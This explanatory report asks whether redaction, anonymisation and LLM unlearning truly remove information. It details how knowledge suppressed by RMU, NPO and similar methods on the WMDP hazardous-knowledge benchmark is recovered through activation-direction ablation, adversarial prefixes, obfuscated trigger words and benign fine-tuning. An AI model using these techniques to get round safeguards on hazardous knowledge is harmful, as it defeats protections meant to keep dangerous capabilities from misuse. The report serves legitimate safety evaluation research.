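# Outputs that look broken but still carry the protected information

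## What it means for protected information to be gone

Redaction, anonymisation and machine unlearning are methods for putting information out of reach while the document or AI model that held it stays in use. In December 2025, the US Justice Department posted a faultily redacted court exhibit online among its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Black boxes covered several paragraphs, but social media users noticed that they could copy the hidden words and paste them into a new document. As Wyatt explained in *A case study in PDF forensics* (2025), the boxes sat on top of text that was still in the file. The department attributed the error to the parties in the earlier lawsuit, saying in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that the redactions dated from the original court filings and that it had reproduced the documents as it held them. Cohen, in *Botched Epstein redactions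 trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, traced the error for CNN to the Virgin Islands attorney general's office, which had filed the document in 2021, and found that only a tiny number of the released files seemed to have the problem. Wyatt examined the department's main release and judged its own redactions there correct, although they are also black boxes and look the same on the page as the faulty ones.

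### Three promises, each made against somebody

When people say that information is gone, they may mean that a model no longer contains it, that an answer does not disclose it, or that a document no longer identifies a person. These are different claims, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish two aims: removal, which means the model no longer knows something, and suppression, which means its answers do not disclose it. They argue that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model that declines every question about a topic may still know all of it. Conversely, a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, train a new model on what remains, and still get pictures that look like Spiderman, because these models generalise beyond their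 training examples. The distinction also matters in law. A request to delete personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may concern the training data and might have nothing to do with the model's outputs.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns data holders that removing names and other direct identifiers is not enough. A document that names nobody can still mention a rare job or a datable event that narrows the candidates to one person. Medical notes, discussed later in this report, have the same problem.

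Each of these promises holds only against an assumed reader, meaning a person or program that is trying to recover the protected information with some stated knowledge, tools and access. Protected information here means the facts, skills or identities that the method is meant to put out of reach. The black boxes in the Epstein exhibit would have worked well against a reader with a printout, but they failed against a reader who had the file and a mouse. We therefore can't say whether information is gone without specifying the reader.

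Privacy lawyers have worked out in more detail than most machine learning researchers how the answer depends on who is reading. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns comments that former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank sent to the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The board passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to tie a comment to its writer. The court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", so a writer could be identifiable to the board and not to Deloitte. Which reader matters also depends on the legal question. For the board's duty to tell people where their data might go, the court held that the relevant viewpoint is the board's own, at the time it collected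 the comments.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took the same relative approach in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this approach, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

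The ICO also describes a reader to test against, the "motivated intruder". This person is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and will make enquiries among people who might know more. The list of likely sources now includes generative AI chatbots. Data holders need to consider only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology of the day. Because these change, the result of the test can go out of date, and the ICO tells data holders to review it from time to time. The result also depends on what a reader already knows. In one of the ICO's examples, an employee sees a statistic about staff absences and works out that it concerns a colleague on long-term sick leave, which a stranger could not have done.

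Researchers who work on models sometimes also specify the reader they have in mind. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, a paper on hazardous knowledge in language models, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assumed for their main test an adversary who reaches the model through a company's interface. This adversary sees the model's output and the scores behind it, but not its internal workings. Someone who has downloaded the model can look inside it and train it further. A promise that protected information is gone may well fail against someone who downloads the model, even if it holds against someone who uses the same model through the interface.

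### Surface tests and semantic tests

Suppose a family wants to keep burglars from learning where the spare key is, and someone leaves two notes on the doorstep. One reads "spr ky undr blu pot bk dor". The other reads "The spare key is in its usual place, so do let yourself in."

A burglar who reads the garbled note would know to go to the blue pot by the back door, even though a spell-checker would flag almost every word. The tidy note has no spelling errors, but it doesn't help him. Anyone who took damage as a sign that the information was gone would therefore misjudge both notes, clearing the garbled one and worrying about the tidy one.

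The spell-checker is a surface test, which checks the form of an output. Other surface tests check for gibberish, a refusal such as "I can't help with that", low word overlap with the original text, or missing names. Handing the notes to a burglar and watching where he goes is a semantic test, which checks whether the assumed reader can still recover the protected information in any form. The result depends on the reader. For example, the sister who knows the usual place learns everything she needs from the tidy note.

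Surface tests are popular because they take little effort. A program can run them on millions of outputs, and nobody has to work out how an attacker might recover the information. A semantic test takes more work. One successful recovery shows that the information was there, but a failed attempt shows only that one reader, with the tools they had, could not recover it, and a more patient reader might still succeed.

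### What the later cases need from machine learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one using those scores. The model's parameters, often billions of other numbers, determine how each layer computes. They are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

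Information is harder to delete from a model than from a database, where an administrator can delete a customer's row. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly find and remove one piece of information from a model's parameters, because training spreads the influence of each example in ways that people cannot readily interpret.

Developers can, however, change the parameters by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, usually to teach it a task or a style. Unlearning often uses the same methods to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material. The forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data on which the model should stay as it was. For their biology experiments, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and ordinary encyclopedia text as the retain set.

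Many unlearning methods put the two sets into a single training objective. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$$

Training lowers $\mathcal{L}_u$. The forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, the retain term $\mathcal{L}_r$ falls as the model stays closer to its original behavior on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term. Such an objective does not require the knowledge to be removed from the parameters. Training can lower the loss just as well by blocking the knowledge from reaching the output, and may do so if that is easier.

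To say what success would be, researchers need a standard for real absence. The usual one is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as the search for a model that comes as close to it as possible:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the retrained reference's probability distribution over all possible outputs. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions that the unlearning method can reach, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $p_u$ is the distribution the method should produce.

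The definition is a good one, but it compares outputs, so a model could satisfy it while its activations still carry the forgotten material. That material would not help someone who sees only the outputs, but it might greatly help someone who has the parameters. Ren and colleagues therefore classify unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it, and they report findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice behave like suppression.

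The reference is also awkward to use. Researchers commonly call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", a phrase Bogen and colleagues deliberately keep in quotation marks. Retraining guarantees that the documents in the forget set had no influence, but the new model may still learn or infer the same facts from the documents that remain. An unlearned model that answers a question about the forget set has therefore not necessarily failed if a retrained model could answer it too. Retraining is also often far too expensive for today's largest models, so many experiments do without a reference and simply test whether the model does better than guessing.

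### WMDP and the gap recovered

A common test of whether a model still has hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), built by Li and colleagues. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by specialists and each checked by at least two experts. To avoid publishing a manual, the team removed sensitive material and asked about knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous knowledge or leads up to it. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks what a malicious user would need. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows.

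Each WMDP question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right. The test software compares the scores that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the highest as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Even a model that can produce only gibberish has a choice recorded for every question, which means that WMDP can find knowledge behind broken text. In that respect it is a semantic test, though an undemanding one, because it poses each question only once and takes the first answer.

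The cases that follow give that reader more to work with. An experimenter intervenes on the unlearned model, for instance by fine-tuning it, and runs the questions again. To compare results across models that started from different heights, one can state the gap recovered, the share of the lost accuracy that the intervention brings back:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the intervention} - \text{unlearned accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{unlearned accuracy}}$$

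The LessWrong post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a typical result. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, originally got 73.2% of the WMDP biology questions right. After treatment with RMU, an unlearning method that leaves a model answering hazardous questions with gibberish, it got 28.0%, not far above guessing. Removing a single direction from the model's activations, a technique called directional ablation, then raised accuracy to 53.9%. This recovered 25.9 of the 45.2 percentage points lost to unlearning, or 57%.

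A result of 0% means that the intervention restored none of the lost accuracy, and 100% means that it restored all of it. This result should be reported with the accuracy after unlearning, because the model may still have the knowledge when the result is 0%. For example, if unlearning lowered accuracy only from 73% to 60% and no intervention could raise it, the gap recovered would be 0%, but the model would still answer most of the questions correctly.

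The 57% figure also needs to be reported with what the experimenter had access to. To find the direction to remove, the experimenter compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, and so already had a model with nothing missing and no practical need to recover anything. The figure is evidence of what was still inside the unlearned model, but it is little evidence of what a thief could do with that model alone.

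A correct choice among four letters also doesn't always reflect understanding. The experimenter read a small sample of what the treated model wrote on questions where its choice had changed. In 40% of these texts the reasoning supported the correct answer; in the rest it contradicted the choice, was incoherent or was irrelevant. Even on questions the model had answered correctly both before and after treatment, only 63% of the texts had sound reasoning, so a good part of the poor reasoning came from the damage to the model rather than from the recovery. Some knowledge had clearly come back, but probably less than the 57% figure suggests.

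## RMU: a model that answers hazardous questions with gibberish

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a fine-tuning method that Li and colleagues published in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark. It scrambles a model's activations when the text concerns a hazardous topic and leaves them nearly unchanged otherwise. RMU was state of the art that year, and *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) still describes it as among the most widely used unlearning methods. But much of what researchers know about how it works internally comes from 2024 experiments on one small open chat model, Zephyr-7B.

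### How the training works

Developers usually train a language model on its outputs, by making some next tokens more likely and others less. RMU works on the activations at one chosen layer instead. Its forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $n_f$ is the number of tokens in it, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of numbers that the model in training computes for that token at the chosen layer. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is another list of the same size, which the developer draws at random before training, scales to length 1 and keeps fixed. The number $c$ sets the length of the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The double bars with the two 2s mean the squared distance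 between $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over passages. The term is small when every token in every hazardous passage produces nearly the same activations, close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$, whatever the passage is about.

The retain term holds the rest of the model in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

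The passage $x_r$, with $n_r$ tokens, comes from the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is what an untouched copy of the original model computes for the same token at the same layer. Training then lowers the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ does the job of $\lambda$ in the general unlearning objective. For Zephyr, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$. They changed parameters in only three of the model's 32 layers, the chosen one and the two before it.

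RMU pushes activations towards a random vector. An earlier version pushed them towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge of the subject. Further tests convinced the team that the direction hardly mattered, and that the method worked by making the activations much larger than the later layers could process. A random direction did equally well, so they switched to one.

Zephyr's scores before and after treatment look very good at first sight. MMLU, in the lower rows, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects.

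| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

Accuracy in the two target areas fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the overall MMLU score fell by one point. But accuracy on harmless virology questions also fell to the level of guessing.

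Shkabrii and colleagues give a reason why neighbouring knowledge suffers. If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the activations for $m$ hazardous tokens and $\bar z$ is their average, the forget term splits into two distances:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\|z_j - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2 = \left\|\bar z - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\|z_j - \bar z\right\|_2^2$$

Training can lower the left side only by moving the average to the target and squeezing the individual activations together around that average. If they all arrive at one point, the later layers receive the same input for every question and cannot distinguish one fact from another. To measure the damage, the team taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then used RMU to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Accuracy on the majors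 fell from 99% to 19%, where guessing gives 12.5%, and tuning RMU's settings did not close the gap. The team's own method, which only weakens the statistical link between the activations and the next token, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%.

### What the user sees

When asked a hazardous biology question about influenza, the RMU-treated Zephyr outputs "The", a couple of line breaks, "The" again, and then blank lines. A question about attacking software on a common type of processor produces a few disconnected words, a stray number and more blank lines. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) derived mathematically that pushing the activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so that it produces wrong or nonsensical text.

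The treated model can also answer harmless questions with gibberish. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked it how to protect oneself from bacteria. It started with sensible advice about washing hands, then recommended a "hand sananitizer", produced a sentence about parts of a journey walking away from a fact, and ended with numbered lines containing a single repeated word. Questions that mentioned viruses or pathogens had similar results. The team suspects a feedback loop, in which a mildly suspicious word in the answer adds some noise, which makes the next words worse, and so on.

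They also found that, in one question about microbes, the noise begins at the word "virulence". The activations before it looked ordinary. From its first token, "vir", onwards, nearly all the activations at layer 7 pointed in almost the same direction, except those of some formatting markers at the end. So RMU had taught the model something like a switch, which certain words turn on and which then stays on for the rest of the text.

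### Taking the noise out

In the summer of 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai spent a few days studying the internals of the same treated Zephyr, which the RMU team had made public. They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original and treated models and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, the layer the training had targeted. The treated model's activations also suddenly became much larger there.

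This suggested a simple account of what RMU had done: in a hazardous context, the early layers add a large fixed vector to the activations, and everything after that has to work through the noise. If that was right, removing the vector should help. Arditi and Chughtai estimated its direction by a difference of means, subtracting the original model's average activations on hazardous prompts from the treated model's, and then deleted whatever part of the activations lay along it:

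$$\hat{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{RMU}} - \bar a_{\text{orig}}}{\left\|\bar a_{\text{RMU}} - \bar a_{\text{orig}}\right\|_2}, \qquad a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{\mathbf{u}})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

In these formulas, $\bar a_{\text{RMU}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{orig}}$ are the two averages, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the estimated direction, $a$ is any activation of the treated model, and $a'$ is the same activation after the ablation. RMU had used separate random targets for biology and cybersecurity, so the ablation removed two estimated directions, one for each subject, at every layer.

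The blank lines disappeared and the model wrote normal English about hazardous subjects again. Its activations moved most of the way back to those of the original model. On WMDP, it recovered about 71% of the gap for biology and about 45% for cybersecurity. This procedure doesn't teach the model any biology, so the knowledge behind those recovered answers must already have been in its parameters.

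But some of the new answers were wrong. The original model had answered the influenza question, which was about drug resistance, by naming a mutation. The repaired model wrote a clear sentence saying that no such mutation was known. A reader who judged by fluency would have mistaken this for a full recovery.

Łucki and colleagues later searched for strings of text that, placed before a question, would undo RMU. Some of these prefixes made the model chatty and confident, but its answers were often wrong. Others restored most of its multiple-choice accuracy, so that it picked the right letter more than half the time, but its written output stayed illegible.

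### How deep the deep part goes

Arditi and Chughtai read their result as evidence of two mechanisms, one shallow and one deep. The shallow one is the added noise, which anyone who knows its direction can remove. The deep one accounts for the knowledge that stayed out of reach after the noise was removed, about 29% of the gap in biology and 55% in cybersecurity.

They had a guess about its cause. A layer contains many small units, called neurons, each of which reacts to some pattern in the activations and then adds something to them. The RMU code changes what a neuron adds but not what it reacts to. A neuron that used to add something useful in response to a hazardous topic may therefore still respond to that topic, but add noise. Deleting the noise would not bring back the useful contribution. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

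A retest of the same model suggests that any deep part is small. Łucki and colleagues reported that removing a single direction raised accuracy on WMDP biology to 54.2%, which by their figures recovers 70% of the gap and agrees with the earlier result. They then estimated a separate direction for each layer and removed each one at its own layer. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model before unlearning. In cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering 93% of the gap to the original model's 42.6%.

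The likely reason is that the noise changes from layer to layer. The noisy activations are nearly parallel at layer 7, but later layers transform them heavily, and by the end they are only loosely similar. A direction taken from one layer would therefore miss much of the noise in the others. On this evidence, most of the unlearning that looked deep in 2024 was noise that the first tool missed. The neuron hypothesis might still explain some errors in written answers, since the retest scored only four-option multiple-choice answers.

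### The attacker RMU was for

Both analyses assume someone who has the model's parameters. The RMU team replied that their paper had mostly considered a customer who uses the model through a company's interface and can also fine-tune it there. Such a customer could train hazardous skills into the model, but the company would apply RMU after that training and before the customer could use the result.

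They also noted that the RMU paper had admitted the weakness. It reports that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the WMDP score, and says that RMU, which changed only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". It is hard to fault RMU for failing against someone who already controls the model's weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a newer model in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. After they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on related material closed 90% of the gap in cybersecurity and 62% in biology.

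The same 2024 paper made stronger claims elsewhere, based on two tests that RMU passed. The first used probes, small classifiers that Li and colleagues trained to read the correct answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and the team took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. The second used GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model answer a question it would normally refuse. GCG needed fewer than 50 steps to succeed against an untreated 34-billion-parameter model. Against the treated version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing, although the team tried just one question from each field.

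Neither result turned out to be evidence that the knowledge had been removed. The probes were reading through the noise. Łucki and colleagues also found almost nothing when they decoded answers from the intermediate layers of the treated Zephyr, yet they restored that model's full score by deleting directions. They also changed the GCG search so that its string comes before the question and is meant to stop the early layers from detecting the topic. One prefix, optimised on six questions, raised accuracy across WMDP biology from 29.9% to 53.9%.

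This matters for the company in the RMU scenario because a customer could type a prefix into an ordinary chat window, even though finding one took access to the parameters. The team found a further hint of the same problem when they broke up the trigger words in questions with stray spaces and symbols. On these altered questions, the treated Zephyr's accuracy came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model's. Although the team had tailored the questions to Zephyr, they also raised the accuracy of a different RMU-treated model by up to 29%.

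### Unlearning or refusal

In the same exchange, a member of the RMU team wondered whether the method should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal. The analysts' answer was close to the distinction between suppression and removal. They compared refusal to a hidden classifier in front of the model. An attacker who tricks the classifier can reach everything behind it, but would gain nothing from the same trick after real unlearning.

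By that standard, RMU does have some advantages over ordinary refusals. A common way around a refusal is to write the opening of a compliant answer and let the model continue as though it had already agreed. Łucki and colleagues tried this with correct openings of various lengths, and the treated Zephyr still produced gibberish. Paraphrasing the question or translating it into a less common language did not help much either.

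But most of the evidence suggests that RMU works like refusal. The model reacts to particular words in a way that blocks the knowledge, and an attacker who prevents the reaction gets the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues compared the two directly by training another copy of Zephyr to decline questions on the WMDP topics. Its biology score fell to 27.9%, about the same as under RMU. Decoding answers from the intermediate layers gave 48.2% for the refusing copy and only 31.8% for RMU, so RMU hid the knowledge better from someone reading the activations. But when they removed one direction per layer, they recovered more from RMU, which scored 64.7%, than from the refusing copy, which scored 50.7%. They conclude that existing unlearning methods do not differ fundamentally from safety training.

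A comparison with the retrained reference supports the same conclusion. A model that had never seen the hazardous papers should respond to a mention of a virus with fluent text that contains errors, rather than blank lines. In an example Shkabrii and colleagues give from a benchmark about fictitious authors, a model retrained without one author's data answered a question about his parents' jobs by inventing two plausible ones. Gibberish on a single topic is a sign that somebody has trained the model to react to that topic.

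RMU does not have to produce gibberish. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with directions that represent concepts inside the model, and added them to the activations on hazardous text. With a direction for truthfulness, Zephyr's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% they got with a random vector, and the model also did better on a test of common misconceptions. They could steer refusal and sentiment in the same way. A developer can therefore choose, more or less freely, what an RMU-style model does instead of answering. Its output on a hazardous question reflects that choice at least as much as what the model still knows.

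## Six unlearned models fine-tuned on school arithmetic

Finding the direction that hid RMU's knowledge required a copy of the original model. Someone who has only the unlearned model can still train it further, even on text unrelated to the forgotten subject. The experimenter who recovered 57% of the gap in Llama-3-8B-Instruct also tried this, in a 2026 study of six unlearned versions of that model. Scale AI had released one version and the research group OPTML the other five, each made with a different method for removing the WMDP biology material. The experimenter fine-tuned all six on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and then ran the biology questions again.

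### The six methods

RMU, one of the six, scrambles activations on hazardous text. GradDiff, short for gradient difference, works on the model's predictions instead. It reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting that text, and trains normally on the retain set. The reversed training has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget texts as answers to avoid, and eases off as they become unlikely. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give its forget term in a form that simplifies to

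$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is a forget text that follows the prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and $\beta$ is a setting. As the ratio falls towards zero, the whole term does too, so lowering the ratio further gains little.

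IDK-AP comes from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with some version of "I don't know". On retain-set questions, a second loss term, answer preservation, makes that reply less likely and keeps the original answer likely.

The last two models, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a penalty meant to stop later fine-tuning from undoing the unlearning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute this penalty on GSM8K by default in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025). If the released models follow the default, their developers had trained them to resist this same kind of fine-tuning on arithmetic.

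### What the arithmetic brought back

The last column gives the gap recovered, relative to the original model's 73.2% on WMDP biology.

| Method | WMDP before | WMDP after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 92% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 48% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% | 37% |
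| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% | 14% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% | 59% (confounded) |

For RMU, the calculation is

$$\frac{69.5-28.1}{73.2-28.1}=\frac{41.4}{45.1}\approx 92\%$$

Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems brought the RMU model's biology score to within four points of the original model's. Its MMLU score fell slightly, so it had not simply become better at exams. As a further control, the experimenter fine-tuned the original Llama in the same way and compared the results.

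GradDiff is a different case because its MMLU score was at the level of guessing before the arithmetic fine-tuning. The model could not answer questions on any subject, so its low biology score was not evidence of selective forgetting. Fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 29.8 points and its WMDP score by 27.7, but this may just have repaired a broken model. Some of the biology knowledge was probably there all along, since arithmetic doesn't teach it, but the 59% does not show that fine-tuning reversed a targeted removal.

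IDK-AP regained only 5.2 of 38.0 lost points, or 14%. That could mean more of the knowledge was gone, or that this fine-tuning was poorly suited to recovering it. The model was also already weak in general, scoring 47.3% on MMLU before the arithmetic fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 62.4% for the same Llama model before unlearning.

The table is better evidence about these six models than about the methods used to make them. Fan and colleagues applied RMU and NPO to the same Llama model, then fine-tuned the results on arithmetic, film-review sentiment and sentence comparison. In multiple-choice tests, they found NPO less robust than RMU, the reverse of the order in the table. Wang and colleagues, working with Zephyr, found that fine-tuning undid RMU faster than NPO, as in the table. During fine-tuning on GSM8K, their RMU model's accuracy rose from 32% to an average of 59%,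 while their NPO model's rose only from 48% to 53%. The original model scored 64%. The settings of each unlearning run probably matter as much as the choice of method.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic may bring back biology because fine-tuning partly reverses the parameter changes made by unlearning. Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which training moves a model's parameters, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between NPO unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning of the original model was −0.92. When they fine-tuned the NPO model after unlearning, the cosine between the new movement and the unlearning was −0.41.

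Recovering the information by fine-tuning on arithmetic is more worrying than recovering it by comparing activations with the original model, because companies routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes. A customer who wanted a better arithmetic tutor could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

### Removing directions from the six models

The experimenter also tested whether the models still knew the biology but were refusing to share it. Arditi and others had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. If refusal was the cause, deleting this direction should make the models give the biology again.

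The test makes sense only if deleting the direction stops the refusals, so the experimenter first checked this on harmful requests not used to find the direction. Only ILU-RMU passed. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Deleting a control direction found in the same way, or random directions, also made no difference.

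The test was uninformative for the other five models. RMU still refused some requests, and GradDiff and both NPO models were too incoherent to judge. IDK-AP, a version of Llama trained to decline biology questions, had no refusals to remove. It refused none of the harmful requests, whereas the original Llama refused 98%.

So refusal did not hide the biology in ILU-RMU, but it can hide knowledge in other models. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a training method for models that take images as well as text. One part of the method is meant to remove the knowledge, and another to teach the model to refuse. Without the first part, the model still refused reliably but forgot less, even when measured by a test that made it choose among given answers.

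The second kind of ablation, which Arditi and Chughtai had used on RMU, used a direction estimated from forget-set text. It recovered 57% of the gap for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. The experimenter confirmed no recovery for GradDiff or NPO-ILU. MMLU scores stayed flat, and control directions again had no significant effect, so general improvement does not explain the gains. But these are best results, and for NPO and IDK-AP they are the best of 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, so they are probably somewhat too high.

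An attacker may not need the forgotten facts to find an activation direction that helps recover them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) estimated one from English text about other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. Adding it to the unlearned model's activations brought back part of the forgotten material in English and other languages, particularly Chinese. The researchers tuned the strength to recover as much as possible, so their figures are a worst case.

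### Right letters and wrong reasons

The doubts about RMU's recovered answers also apply to ILU-RMU. After the forget-set ablation, the reasoning supported the newly correct answer in 47% of the ILU-RMU texts that the experimenter read and 40% of the RMU texts. In another 10% of the ILU-RMU texts and 23% of the RMU texts, the model chose the right letter but gave no reasoning to support it. The remaining texts contradicted the choice or were incoherent.

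Here too, some of the damage did not come from the ablation. On questions that ILU-RMU answered correctly both before and after the ablation, the reasoning was sound in 60% of the texts, close to RMU's 63%. Across all these groups, 30% to 43% of the texts were contradictory or incoherent, compared with about 7% for the original Llama.

The samples were small. The percentages are all consistent with groups of 30 texts, and at that size a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 58%. The difference between 40% and 63% could be chance. After the arithmetic fine-tuning, the experimenter read an even smaller sample, without blinding, and saw a similar pattern. It is reasonable to conclude that benchmark recovery exceeded genuine recovery, but not to estimate by how much.

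The NPO model wrote gibberish in reply to everything, yet its WMDP score rose to 49.3% with fine-tuning and 56.4% with ablation. Fan and colleagues examined the scores their own NPO model gave to possible next tokens. The four answer letters all had similarly low scores, far below those of the junk it produced. For one question about viruses, that junk was "@nate" over and over. WMDP compares only the four letters, so a small shift can change which one scores highest.

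The experimenter seems to have been too quick to dismiss NPO-ILU's rise to 44.3% as a shift of this kind. Random shifts would leave accuracy near 25%, so the scores must carry some information about which answers are right. Someone could use that information to choose among four candidate answers, but not to get the model to write the answer.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, measured this difference directly by scoring the same questions in two ways. The usual way picks the most probable letter. The other ignores the letters and picks the answer whose full text is most probable, averaged over its length:

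$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the four answers, and $|a|$ is the length of an answer. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when the team scored the answers' letters but not when it scored their text, and the shortfall was clearest for NPO. With the adversarial prefix that had worked on RMU, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the team checked the answers the model wrote out.

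However, fine-tuning can also restore written answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked Zephyr 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with NPO lowered the average to 1, and fine-tuning on general background about the subject raised it to 5.08. With GradDiff, the same fine-tuning raised the average from 1.09 to 5.2. GPT-4 rated how good and relevant the replies were, which is less strict than checking them against an answer key, but gibberish would not have scored 5. RMU's multiple-choice answers were easy to restore, but the team could not get the model to complete sentences about the forgotten material.

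### Did the fine-tuning teach the facts again?

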